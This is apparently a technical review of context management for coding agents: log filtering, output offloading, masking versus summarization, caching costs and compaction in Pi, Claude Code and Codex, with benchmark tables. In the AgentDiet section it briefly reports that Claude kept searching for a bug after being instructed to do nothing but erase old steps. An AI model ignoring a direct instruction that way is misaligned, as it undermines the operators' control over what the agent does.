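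A small trained model can pick out the relevant lines. The agent or its harness supplies a question such as "Which error stopped the build?", and the model copies out lines 1,113 to 1,115. The model may pick the wrong block, and it may have to process a long log in pieces.

A general-purpose model can summarize the log chunk by chunk and then merge the summaries. Splitting this log into 500-line chunks that overlap by 25 lines gives four chunks, with the error in the third. The model has to read all 45,000 tokens to produce a paragraph, which might mention that OpenSSL is missing but leave out the file and line that need it.

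Offloading saves the whole log to a file and gives the agent an excerpt and the file's location. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a version for the Pi agent. Output up to a set length reaches the agent unchanged. For anything longer, the agent gets the beginning, a notice with the full size and file path, and the end. Neither end of our log contains the error, but searching the file for "error:" finds it at line 1,115. The search takes an extra turn, but none of the log is lost.

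### Eleven methods on 35 real failures

Oin compared eleven ways of preparing a log in LogDx-CI, using the 35 GitHub Actions failures described in the previous section. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini each received the prepared log and had one call to name the cause. A program scored every diagnosis against a reference answer, checking, among other things, whether the model identified the right type of failure, mentioned the required evidence and quoted real lines. It deducted points for false claims.

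In a second test, Sonnet 4.6 worked as an agent that started from the same prepared log but could also search and read the full log for up to five turns. The table gives the average scores. The token counts for the two summaries include the model calls that wrote them.

| What the model received | Tokens per case | Score, one call | Score, agent | Tool calls by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error filter; if over 120,000 tokens, RTK's error mode or the last 200 lines | 19,844 | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.97 |
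| Error filter; if over 120,000 tokens, the last 200 lines | 19,753 | 0.666 | 0.735 | 1.00 |
| Summary by GPT-5 mini | 537,638 | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.37 |
| Error filter | 88,355 | 0.639 | 0.722 | 1.20 |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,681,520 | 0.632 | 0.690 | 0.71 |
| Last 200 lines | 6,108 | 0.614 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
| Error filter; if over 4,000 tokens, RTK's error mode | 19,892 | 0.573 | 0.737 | 1.40 |
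| RTK, error mode | 19,850 | 0.470 | 0.708 | 1.66 |
| Full log | 275,248 | 0.353 | 0.688 | 1.68 |
| RTK, read mode | 274,289 | 0.349 | 0.735 | 1.46 |
| RTK, log mode | 810 | 0.249 | 0.689 | 2.60 |

With one call, the two best hybrid filters scored almost twice as high as the full log. The last 200 lines came close at under a third of the tokens, so the end of most of these logs must have held much of what the model needed. RTK's log mode cut the average log to 810 tokens and did worst. The model gave a confident but wrong diagnosis in 13% of cases with RTK's log mode and in none with the full log.

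The full log scored low partly because some logs were too long. Oin found that above about 120,000 tokens the two Claude models tended to give no diagnosis, so the hybrids switch methods at that length. Models with million-token windows might do better, although GPT-5 mini scored only 0.367 on the full logs, about the same as Sonnet 4.6.

Once the model could query the log itself, the gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 0.42 to 0.06. The agent made up for a poor starting point with more tool calls, making 2.60 per case after RTK's log mode and 0.97 after the best hybrid. The ranking within that 0.06 range probably means little, because two nearly identical inputs gave scores almost that far apart. RTK's read mode removed almost nothing from the logs, yet the agent scored 0.735 with it and 0.688 with the full log.

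The price varied much more than the agent's scores did. Per case, the last 200 lines cost $0.012, the best hybrids $0.031, the GPT-5 mini summary $0.18, the full log $0.39 and the Haiku summary $1.76. Most of the Haiku summary's cost is overhead from running Haiku through Claude Code.

Oin reports that the error filter keeps too much of a log when words such as "error" and "failed" appear throughout normal progress output. It turned a 31,000-line log from the Rust compiler's tests into 161,000 tokens and a 10,000-line Node.js log into 359,000, and both Claude models then gave no answer. Taking the last 200 lines avoids this because the number of lines is fixed whatever they contain. Oin also found that RTK's error mode removed details the model needed, namely the comparisons of expected and actual values from failed tests and parts of structured compiler errors. In five of the eight newer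 cases where the 4,000-token hybrid switched to RTK, the plain filter would have done better.

Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the benchmark's reference answers, and only Oin checked them. Oin estimates that adding more cases could move the averages by up to 0.05, more than the gap between the best hybrid and the plain error filter. Oin also chose the 120,000-token threshold using the same 35 logs, which favors the hybrids. RTK ran with its standard settings and on saved logs instead of live commands. With live commands, it can match its rules to the tool that produced the output.

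### Rules for each command

RTK's website advertises cutting "up to 90% of command output noise", but this may not lower the bill. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) measured both billed cost and success. With Claude Sonnet 5, a variant called RTK-ML cost about 10% more than no compression, with an uncertainty range from 5% cheaper to 28% more expensive, so it did not clearly save money. The agent succeeded in 231 of 237 runs, so the compression did not stop it from working.

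In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one attempt to fix Go code by quoting the passage to replace. Aggressive compression had rewritten or dropped some of those passages, so the quotations no longer matched the file and the patches would not apply. This problem matters more for source code than for logs, but many harnesses run both through the same filter.

Fixed rules also have to anticipate what each tool prints. TACO, the system by Ren and colleagues, has a language model write the rules as the agent works. A rule says which outputs it applies to, which lines to keep, which to remove, and how much to leave in any case. When no rule covers an output, the model writes a new one. If the agent asks for the full text or repeats a command to see more, TACO treats that as a complaint, suspends the rule and replaces it with a more cautious one. Rules that work go into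 a shared pool for later tasks. The pool ranks each rule by

confidence × (number of successful uses + 1)

and confidence falls when the agent complains.

TACO leaves any output that contains an explicit error unchanged. In our example, it could condense the package installation output if that was a separate command, but the agent would still receive all 600 lines of the failed build. This avoids losing the error but saves no tokens on failure logs.

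Ren and colleagues tested TACO with MiniMax M2.5 on six benchmarks. Success did not change on CompileBench. On the other five, the solve rate rose by 0.8 to 3.0 points and token use fell by 2.7% to 27.0%. The smallest saving was on Terminal-Bench 2, far less than they had removed by hand. They also compared TACO with simpler methods on that benchmark, using Qwen3-Coder-480B.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens saved |
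|---|---|---|
| No compression | 23.9% ± 2.9 | – |
| 200 rules written by people | 24.3% ± 2.2 | 17.9% |
| Rules written by a model once per task | 19.7% ± 1.6 | 7.1% |
| Summary by a model | 20.3% ± 3.2 | 21.3% |
| TACO | 25.9% ± 1.5 | 10.8% |

The two-point gain over no compression is smaller than the variation between runs, but all six models that Ren and colleagues tried on Terminal-Bench improved. With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent using TACO solved eight tasks that the plain agent failed, and failed four that the plain agent solved. The summaries and the one-off rules did worse than leaving the output alone, which suggests that careless compression can lower scores by a few points.

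The 200 human-written rules saved more tokens than TACO and solved about as many tasks, given the spread between runs. Writing them is a lot of work, but people only have to do it once. TACO's rules also evolved over several passes through the same benchmark, without access to the answers but with repeated exposure to the tasks' output. Ren and colleagues then froze the rules and found that they still worked, but this test also used Terminal-Bench 2, so it is less clear how well a mature set of rules would transfer to a new project.

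### Models that pick the relevant lines

LogSieve, by Barnes and colleagues, removes the lines they had labelled irrelevant in their 20 Android logs. The average log lost 42% of its lines and 40% of its tokens. Long logs tended to shrink more, so the total across all 20 fell by half.

They then gave GPT-4o the full and the shortened log and asked it each time to name the category of failure. The two answers matched for 16 of the 20 logs. Removing the same share of lines at random gave 14 matches, so the careful selection gained two, which could easily be chance. A match also doesn't show that the answer is right, and GPT-4o might give different answers if it read the same log twice. Random removal may do well because the failure appears on more than one line in many logs, though it would have a 42% chance of deleting line 1,115 from ours.

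People cannot label every log, so Barnes and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do it and reported 97% accuracy. Accuracy may be lower on a new project, because lines from the same log seem to have been in both the training and the test data. Two of the three sets of results also match to three decimals for all ten classifiers, although they come from quite different ways of representing the text. This looks like a copying error.

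In *Squeez*, Kovács (2026) trained a model for the wider range of output that coding agents read. It takes a question and one tool output and returns the relevant lines word for word. Kovács started from Qwen 3.5 2B, which is small enough to run alongside the agent with little compute. The training data came from running 14 types of tool on the projects in SWE-bench, plus invented outputs in other languages. The test set has 618 examples that Kovács checked by hand.

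| Method | Share of relevant lines found | Share of text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Squeez | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, no special training | 75% | 92% |
| BM25, best 10% of lines | 22% | 90% |
| First 10% of lines | 14% | 91% |
| Last 10% of lines | 5% | 91% |

Keeping the last lines did poorly in Kovács's test but well in LogDx-CI, which kept the last 200, and the two tests use different material. About a third of Kovács's examples are file reads, where the useful part can be anywhere. The outputs are also short. Even those from type checkers, the longest of the common kinds, average 3,418 tokens, so 10% of an output is often only a handful of lines. LogDx-CI's logs all come from failed jobs, which often stop soon after the error.

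For the same reason, the test is weak evidence about logs of thousands of lines. Kovács capped training examples at 20,000 tokens, less than half of our invented log, and another model generated many of the build logs. When the answer was not in the output, Squeez correctly returned nothing in 80% of cases, compared with 7% for the larger Qwen model. But it missed 14% of the relevant lines, and Kovács did not test whether an agent fixes more or fewer bugs with it. SWE-Pruner, the earlier tool by Wang, Shi and colleagues, was tested this way and showed no clear effect on success. A follow-up, *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026), takes its relevance scores from the coding model itself. In one example it kept 18 lines of a 44-line file, while the reference answer kept 23.

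Any method that calls another model has to earn back that call. Kumar and Pandey worked out when it does. Without a summary, every later call includes the log at the cached price. A summary by a cheaper model costs one reading at that model's full price. If the summary is very short, it pays for itself when

calls remaining > cheap model's input price / main model's cached price

At the example prices of $0.15 per million tokens for the cheap model and $0.30 for the main model, the price ratio is 0.5, so one remaining call is enough to recover the cost of shortening the log. For our 45,000-token log, the cheap model's reading costs under one cent, and each later call saves a little over one cent.

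When Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of their 600 runs, cutting long outputs saved as much as having a cheap model summarize them, or slightly more. This held at every length threshold they tried, and the largest difference was 0.17 percentage points. They measured only cost, so a summary could still be worth having if it keeps an error that cutting would remove.

### What agents do with a shortened log

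Whether a cut does harm depends on what the agent does next. Kumar and Pandey examined the 518 outputs that the harness cut in their runs. In 468 cases the harness added advice, such as to narrow the search with `grep -n`, and the agent's next command was narrower 76.9% of the time. In the other 50 cases the harness only marked that text was missing, and the agent narrowed its query 44.0% of the time. No agent repeated the same command, and only one of those given advice stopped working.

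The difference is too large to be chance, but the advice may not explain all of it, since the cases with and without advice may involve different commands or harnesses. The data also do not show whether the agents found the deleted text. Even so, a line of advice adds almost nothing to the log's length, and Kumar and Pandey recommend that any harness that deletes text report the deletion and offer a way to recover the text.

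OpenDev, the harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, does both. It saves any output longer than 8,000 characters to a file and puts a 500-character preview in the history, with the file's path and number of lines. For our log, the preview would be about four lines of package installation. OpenDev also suggests that agents that can start sub-agents have one search the file, and that other agents search it in parts. Without this distinction, a sub-agent may waste a turn trying to start its own sub-agent.

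OpenDev's developer reports that after this change, sessions lasted 30–40 turns before overflow, up from 15–20. This is one person's account of one product, not a controlled test. The figures also reflect some short outputs, because OpenDev had already begun replacing most results with one-line notes, such as the number of lines a command printed.

*ContextSniper* (Luk, Najafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that filters long output by what the agent is looking for and keeps the original available. In a comparison on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the agent used 51.5% fewer tokens with the system, and the number of tasks solved differed by only one. But the system also replaces the agent's file search with an index, so the saving from filtering alone is unknown.

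The best output limit is just as uncertain. *Harness or Model?* (2026) describes an attempt to compare limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes per output on 12 tasks. The researchers had stored only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so they could not tell whether the lower limit had ever cut anything, and they withdrew their earlier conclusion.

### From a short log to a working fix

Finding the error is only part of a repair. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) contains 567 failed CI runs from 103 Python projects. A repair succeeds only if the project's own CI workflow passes when rerun with the patch, including formatting, dependency and configuration checks as well as tests.

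One system splits the log into pieces that fit the model's window and, if there are too many, keeps the most recent. It adds earlier pieces only if they contain an explicit sign of failure, such as an exception or a nonzero exit code. The model reads the pieces in turn, updating a summary of the failure and a list of the files mentioned. Later steps use the summary to find the faulty code, starting from recently changed files, and to write one patch.

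GPT-5 mini repaired 18.9% of the failures, DeepSeek-Coder 15.9%, DeepSeek-Chat 13.2% and GPT-4o mini 7.9%. All four are well behind today's leading models.

When Muna and colleagues used BM25 to select pieces of the log instead of reading it in segments, GPT-5 mini's repair rate fell to 10.6%, and it ranked a correct file first in 19.4% of cases, down from 45.3%. Reading in segments used about 196,000 tokens per failure, compared with 24,000 for BM25. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reading in segments, because the BM25 version made only 408 calls to analyze 567 logs, so at least 159 failures seem to have had no log analysis.

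But log length cannot explain most of the failed repairs. Success depended heavily on the type of problem. GPT-5 mini repaired 35.5% of formatting failures, where the tool names the file and can often correct it automatically. It repaired 13.0% of test failures, one of 34 configuration errors and none of 48 failed package installations. A version conflict may take up only two lines in the log, and those lines do not show which of the two requirements to relax. That information is in the project's files or in how its packages work together, so even a perfect summary of the log would omit it.

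Many CI jobs also stop at the first failing step. A patch that fixes the reported error may therefore fail on a second error that was not in the log, and the model had only one attempt in this test. Of GPT-5 mini's 455 patches that applied, 107 passed.

Finding the right file was not enough either. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Coder each ranked a correct file first in 42.5% of cases, but DeepSeek-Coder repaired twice as many failures. In our example, a model that is given line 1,115 still has to choose between installing OpenSSL's development package on the CI machine, correcting an include path and making the TLS code optional.

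## Should old tool output be deleted or summarized?

File reads and test reports stay in the history even if new logs are shortened before the agent reads them. By turn 50 the agent may need few of them, but the harness still sends them with every model call. The harness can delete them, have a model summarize them, or leave them alone until the window is nearly full. In most tests, agents solve about as many tasks with deletion as with summarization. Results vary more on whether either method saves money.

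### The two policies

Masking keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands but replaces old tool output with a placeholder, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." With a window of M turns, the harness sends the output of the latest M turns in full and masks the output of every earlier turn.

Summarization has two settings, N and M. The harness waits until N + M turns have built up since the last summary. A model then reads the previous summary and the oldest N of those turns, including the agent's own reasoning, and writes a new summary that replaces them. The latest M turns stay unchanged.

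Suppose the model writes m = 300 tokens per turn and the tools return o = 1,600. Leaving out the starting text, the full history after t turns is t × (m + o), or 114,000 tokens after 60 turns. With masking it is

t × m + M × o

With M = 10, that gives 60 × 300 + 10 × 1,600 = 34,000 tokens. With N = 21 and M = 10, the harness would have summarized after turns 31 and 52, so the context would hold a summary and turns 43 to 60. The table assumes a 1,000-token summary.

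| Turns so far | Full history | Masking | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57,000 | 25,000 | 57,000 |
| 60 | 114,000 | 34,000 | 35,200 |
| 100 | 190,000 | 46,000 | 31,400 |
| 250 | 475,000 | 91,000 | 37,100 |

Masking slows context growth from 1,900 tokens per turn to 300. The context still grows because the agent's own text remains, so a 122,000-token window would fill after about 350 turns instead of 64. Summarization also condenses the agent's text, which keeps the context between about 20,000 and 60,000 tokens however long the run lasts, provided the summaries stay short. In this example, masking keeps the context below that 60,000-token peak for about the first 145 turns, and most benchmark runs end well before then.

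### The Complexity Trap

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested both policies with these settings in SWE-agent, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and with a limit of 250 turns. They used three models and ran two of them with and without "thinking", in which the model writes extra reasoning before it acts. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarization |
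|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both policies roughly halved the cost in four of the five rows. In the row for Qwen3-32B with thinking, the median run lasted only 15 turns, so most runs ended long before the first summary was due at turn 31.

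In the first four rows, the differences in tasks solved are small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking solved 4.0 percentage points fewer tasks with masking and 9.0 points fewer with summarization. The loss with masking could also be chance (p = 0.04, in a table with ten such comparisons), but the loss with summarization is too large for that.

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its tests on search agents, masking helped when the search tool returned more than the model could sift through, but it could hurt stronger models by removing evidence they would have used. This does not explain why Qwen3-Coder, which solved more tasks than Gemini, lost nothing.

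Summarization was usually no cheaper than masking, partly because generating the summaries made up as much as 7.2% of the cost of a task. Each summary requires processing text that cannot be read from the cache. Summarization also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summarization, 44 with masking and 50 with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. When they had the summarizing model also criticize the agent's progress, runs grew even longer and the agent solved no more tasks.

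The best window depends on the harness. In OpenHands, masking with M = 10 did much worse than summarization on 50 tasks, and it caught up only when the researchers raised M to 58. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts at a command in the history, while SWE-agent drops some of them, so ten turns of OpenHands history contain less useful material.

Lindenbauer and colleagues also combined masking with summarization. Their hybrid masks output older than ten turns and summarizes only once 43 turns are waiting to be summarized. The summarizing model receives the original output, not the placeholders. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the hybrid cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarization alone, and it solved about one more task. When the threshold was 21 turns instead of 43, the hybrid lost its cost advantage because the harness paid for frequent summaries and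 kept changing text that the provider had cached.

### Rewriting one step at a time

A harness can also summarize continuously, one turn at a time. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) read 100 runs of a leading agent on SWE-bench Verified and found three kinds of waste in nearly all of them. Some text was useless from the start, such as lists of cache files. Some was redundant, because an edit command repeats the old code and the tool's reply repeats the new code. Some had expired, such as files the agent opened while looking for the right one.

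After each step, AgentDiet has a cheaper model rewrite a single recent turn. The model sees only that turn and a few around it, and the harness skips turns that are already short. Because the change is near the end of the history, the provider has to reprocess little. In one run, an agent printed a full test report with a single failure. The rewriting model, GPT-5 mini, replaced the list of passing tests with a short note and kept the failure, which cut the turn from 1,995 tokens to 259.

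Xiao and colleagues first tried giving the agent a tool to erase its own old steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often did not use it. In one test, Claude kept looking for the bug even after receiving an instruction to do nothing but erase.

Across two models and two benchmarks, AgentDiet cut input tokens by 40–60% and total cost by 21–36%, with about the same success rate. Plain deletion did almost as well, so these results are a weak reason to add a second model. Kumar and Pandey point out that the AgentDiet paper also tested a version that deletes the text without calling a model. It cost 65.5% as much as the unmodified agent and passed 58% of tasks, while the best of five rewriting models cost 65.2% and passed 60%.

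The comparison may even understate how well deletion can work. Kumar and Pandey describe this version as removing only the tool output, but Lindenbauer and colleagues say it removes whole turns, including the agent's reasoning. If they are right, masking only the tool output might have done better.

### How caching changes the bill

The savings above depend on the price of cached text. Masking an output invalidates the cache from that point on. With M = 10, this happens on every turn, so the provider must reprocess the latest ten turns at full price.

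After 60 turns of the example run, with cached tokens at a tenth of the full price, the masked call is less than a third as long as the full-history call but costs 56% more. The full history has 112,100 cached tokens and 1,900 new ones, which cost as much as 13,110 full-price tokens. The masked history has 15,000 cached tokens and 19,000 that the provider must process again, which cost as much as 20,500 full-price tokens. Masked calls become cheaper only after about 105 turns, and the run has to last about 200 turns before masking saves money overall.

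In *Context Has a Price*, Yang and colleagues give the general rule. Removing text pays when

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

Deleting old tool output saves money only if R × c × B > S × (1 − c), where B is the number of tokens removed, S is the number that follow them in the prompt, R is the number of calls still to come, and c is the cached price as a fraction of the full price. For example, at c = 0.1, deleting a 1,000-token output with 5,000 tokens after it saves money only if more than 45 calls remain. Deletion is therefore more likely to save money when it removes a lot of text at once, early in a run.

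They then ran agents on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table shows how much each method changed the cost per task compared with leaving the history alone. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Method | Cached text at a tenth of full price | No cache discount |
|---|---|---|
| Masking every turn, M = 10 | +116%, +87% | −19%, −25% |
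| Masking in batches, by the rule above | +3%, +2% | −26%, −21% |
| Summarization | +22%, +28% | −14%, +3% |
| Rewriting in the style of AgentDiet | +36%, +31% | +4%, +7% |

Neither form of masking clearly changed the share of tasks solved. Summarization saved money at the discounted price for one other model, Qwen3.8-27B, but that model's share of tasks solved was 7.8 points lower with it.

Other tests gave similar results. In SWE-agent, the harness that Lindenbauer and colleagues used, masking at every turn doubled the cost at the discounted price. With GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs are long, masking at every turn raised the cost by 38%, but masking in batches lowered it by 13%.

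Part of the problem is how agents respond to missing text. Masking in batches would have saved 3–22% at the discounted price if Qwen3.6-27B had taken the same actions as before, but it took more steps, which used up the saving. Yang and colleagues tried 33 combinations of method, model and harness, and none was cheaper than doing nothing across the range of current prices, where cached text costs 2.5–10% as much as new text.

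These results fit only some of Lindenbauer and colleagues' figures. They priced Qwen3-32B without a cache discount, and masking does save money without one. But their Gemini costs came from the charges Google's service reported, and masking cut those by more than half. Google's cache may have missed more often than the ideal cache Yang and colleagues assumed. A few very long runs, where masking does best, may also account for much of the average cost.

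Kumar and Pandey's data also suggest that trimming saves little when outputs are small. In their 600 runs, the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a log scale), while average output size explained 4%. Some of the link between turns and cost is inevitable, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. But a method that trims outputs can easily lose money if it adds turns. Even an ideal method that shrank every output to 5% of its length, immediately and for free, would have saved only 48–60%.

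### Five policies and four window sizes

If shortening the history often saves nothing, the main reason to do it is to keep a run from overflowing. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, measured how much that matters. They built a harness in which they could change one component at a time and ran it with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. They compared five policies:

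- **No management.** The run ends with an error when it outgrows the window.
- **Masking.** When the history reaches 85% of the usable window, the harness replaces bulky old outputs with a note of their length.
- **Masking with recall.** The harness also saves the original outputs, and the agent can fetch one back by its number.
- **Summarization.** At 85%, the same model that does the coding summarizes the oldest turns under fixed headings, such as the files touched, the errors met and the next step.
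- **Staged.** The harness masks output at 60%, with recall, and summarizes only if the history still reaches 85%.

All four managed policies keep the starting text and the most recent turns, up to about 30% of the window. Unlike masking with M = 10, they remove nothing until space runs short.

The models were three sizes of Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 of Terminal-Bench 2.1. These runs covered 160 settings, and another 16 tested planning and tool choice, for 176 in all. The table shows the SWE-bench Verified results, averaged over the four models.

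| Policy | Solved, 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | Cost per task, 32K | Cost per task, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 10.0% | 34.3% | 45.2% | 48.1% | $0.31 | $1.42 |
| Masking | 44.9% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 50.8% | $1.29 | $1.55 |
| Masking with recall | 45.7% | 50.0% | 50.6% | 51.4% | $1.32 | $1.55 |
| Summarization | 46.3% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 50.0% | $1.02 | $1.57 |
| Staged | 45.7% | 49.3% | 50.9% | 50.9% | $0.94 | $1.48 |

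Each of the four managed policies more than quadrupled the share of tasks solved with the smallest window, but they added an average of 2.7 points with the largest. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8 as the window grew. The four policies performed similarly throughout.

The gain shrank with larger context windows because fewer runs overflowed without management. On SWE-bench, 78.7% of unmanaged runs overflowed at 32,000 tokens and 8.7% at 128,000. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 61.0% and 12.1%. With any of the four management policies, no run overflowed at any window size.

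The largest Nemotron model depended most on context management. With no management and a 32,000-token window, it solved 6.4% of SWE-bench tasks, fewer than the smallest Nemotron (9.4%), probably because it takes more turns to finish. Summarization raised the largest model's score to 58.4%. It still gained 5 to 8 points at 128,000 tokens, while the smallest Nemotron and Mistral gained almost nothing.

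At 32,000 tokens, context management mainly let agents work longer. Without it, the median run on SWE-bench ended after 20–30 turns, depending on the model, and most runs stopped while the agent was still looking for the bug. With it, the medians were 50–180 turns, long enough to edit the code and test the change. Agents divided their turns between searching, editing and testing in much the same way under every policy. At 128,000 tokens, the median length was almost the same with or without management.

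This is some evidence that old output does little harm to accuracy as long as it fits in the context window. If it were a serious problem, agents with shortened histories should have clearly outperformed agents with full ones at 128,000 tokens. Agents with shortened histories also solved about five points fewer tasks at 32,000 tokens than at 128,000, so heavy cutting does reduce accuracy. The test did not cover contexts of several hundred thousand tokens, where accuracy may fall further.

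Agents rarely used the recall tool to retrieve output the harness had removed. Fan and colleagues tested the tool in 64 settings, and in 36 of them no agent used it. Agents averaged 0.54 calls per task at 32,000 tokens and 0.007 at 128,000. In 32 matched comparisons, agents solved more tasks with masking and recall than with masking alone in 15, fewer in 14 and the same number in three. The smallest Nemotron used the tool most, making 4.3 calls per task on Terminal-Bench, where its solve rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than without the tool.

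One reason is that the harness removed little when windows were larger, so agents had less to recall. They could also read a file or run a test again, which gives the current version instead of an old one, and the recall tool's description advised them to do this when they could. Recall is most useful for output that an agent can't reproduce, such as the log of a test that fails only sometimes, and benchmark tasks rarely depend on such output. Agents do recall a lot when a harness removes text they are still using, as in the 681-turn session described earlier.

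The staged policy was the cheapest of the managed policies on average at every window size, because early masking often made a summary unnecessary. Masking alone was expensive in small windows. For the largest Nemotron with a 32,000-token window, it cost $2.57 per task, compared with $1.25 for summarization, because masked runs stayed close to the full window. But Fan and colleagues list one input price, with no discount for cached text, so the ranking could change under the prices that Yang and colleagues studied.

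Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once, on models well behind today's best, with windows at most an eighth the size. Still, their results and the caching rule support the same approach. A harness should leave the history alone while it fits comfortably, then mask old output in one large batch, and summarize only if masking does not free enough space. Commercial agents mostly wait until the window is nearly full and then summarize without masking first. The next section covers what summarizing loses.

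### Storing old output as vectors or images

Both deletion and summarization lose the exact text. Some researchers have tried to keep more of it by storing old output in a form that takes fewer tokens. A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it, so a program with access to the model's internals can give it vectors that each represent a longer stretch of text.

Zou, Wang and Hao (2026), in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say*, replaced old tool output with about one vector for every 16 tokens and kept the agent's own text and the latest K outputs as ordinary text. They trained two 4-billion-parameter models on 35,140 successful coding runs. The training rewarded a model for predicting the same next tokens from the vectors as the original model predicts from the full text, and penalized it for changing its behaviour on ordinary text. They tested the method on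 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with K = 3 for all three methods that shorten the history.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, solved | Qwen3-4B, tokens per call | SWE-Master-4B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 14.5% | 43,600 | 27.5% |
| Vectors | 12.1% | 24,800 | 21.8% |
| Masking | 12.2% | 20,100 | 17.6% |
| SWE-Pruner | 13.4% | 29,100 | 24.0% |

Vectors beat masking for only one of the two models, and agents solved fewer tasks with either method than with the full text. SWE-Master-4B scored nearly six points lower with vectors, but its calls were less than half as long.

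Vectors looked better when Zou and colleagues limited the context to 32,000 tokens and stopped any run that went over. On 199 tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 42 with vectors, 26 with masking and 31 with the original model and full text. Some of that lead must be chance, because the version with vectors solved at most 36 tasks with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a looser limit alone should not make an agent worse.

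Vectors preserve exact strings poorly. Zou and colleagues took 358 strings that agents had quoted in later commands and asked a model that reads such vectors to reproduce them. It got 15% exactly right at 16 tokens per vector and only 20% at four. Because edits depend on exact quotation, Zou and colleagues kept the latest outputs as text. When even the newest output was stored as vectors (K = 0), Qwen3-4B solved 37 tasks instead of 68.

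He and colleagues found the same weakness with a method that needs no training. The early layers of their model read the whole context. The method then merges passages that the model's internal memory can already predict, but leaves identifiers, numbers and similar values alone. They tested it mainly on office work, question answering and AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. With the method, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of AppWorld tasks using about a fifth less attention computation, compared with 32.1% without it. When the method merged exact values too, the success rate fell to 20.8%. A vector compressor that other researchers had trained in advance scored 6.6%.

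In that experiment, merging the selected passages into vectors was little better than deleting them. When He and colleagues deleted the passages, the agent still solved 32.7% of the tasks, a difference of about one task. Choosing what to remove and protecting exact values seems to have mattered more than how the rest was stored.

Developers who use GPT or Claude through an API can't feed vectors into the model, but they can send images, and a page of text may take fewer tokens as an image. *TraceLite* (2026) describes a harness that keeps recent output as text, turns older output into compact images, and drops output that a later edit has made obsolete. With GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 78.25% of tasks, more than the other compression methods in the same test. It used 33% fewer input tokens and cost 21% less. Cost probably fell less than token use because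 many of the removed tokens were cached and therefore cheap.

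## How does work carry on once the window is full?

Most commercial agents carry on by compaction, in which the harness has a model summarize the session so far and replaces most of the history with the summary. To see the exact text of a file or command output that was replaced, the agent has to open the file or run the command again.

### Compaction in Pi, Claude Code and Codex

Of the three products, Pi has the most detailed public description. According to Pi's *Compaction Reference*, compaction starts by default when

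context tokens > context window − 16,384

On a model with a million-token window, that is at about 983,600 tokens. Pi then takes these steps:

1. It counts back from the end of the history until it has about 20,000 tokens, and makes a cut there. Earendil puts this at roughly 5 to 20 turns. The cut never separates a command from its output.
2. It converts everything before the cut to plain text, leaving out the model's reasoning and shortening each tool output to 2,000 characters.
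3. It sends this text to a model in a separate request. The model writes a summary under fixed headings, including the goal, the user's constraints, progress, key decisions and next steps. If the session already has a summary, the request includes that too.
4. It adds lists of the files the agent has read and changed, which grow from one compaction to the next.
5. It continues with the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the summary and the 20,000 tokens it kept. The provider has to process the kept turns again.

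If the agent had printed the 1,500-line CI log from the earlier example, the 2,000-character limit would leave the summarizing model with about 16 lines of package installation. The missing header would reach the summary only if the agent had already named it in its own text.

Claude Code's summary covers the user's requests, the files the agent examined or changed (with important snippets), errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. Anthropic notes that full tool output and intermediate reasoning are lost. The harness then reloads some text from disk, including the project's main instruction file and notes saved from earlier sessions. It reloads instructions in a subdirectory only when the agent next opens a file there.

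Claude Code also re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files. According to Anthropic, it restores only the path for any file over 5,000 tokens. At ten tokens per line, that limit is about 500 lines, so roughly half of the needed files in Qin and Xie's benchmark would come back as only a path.

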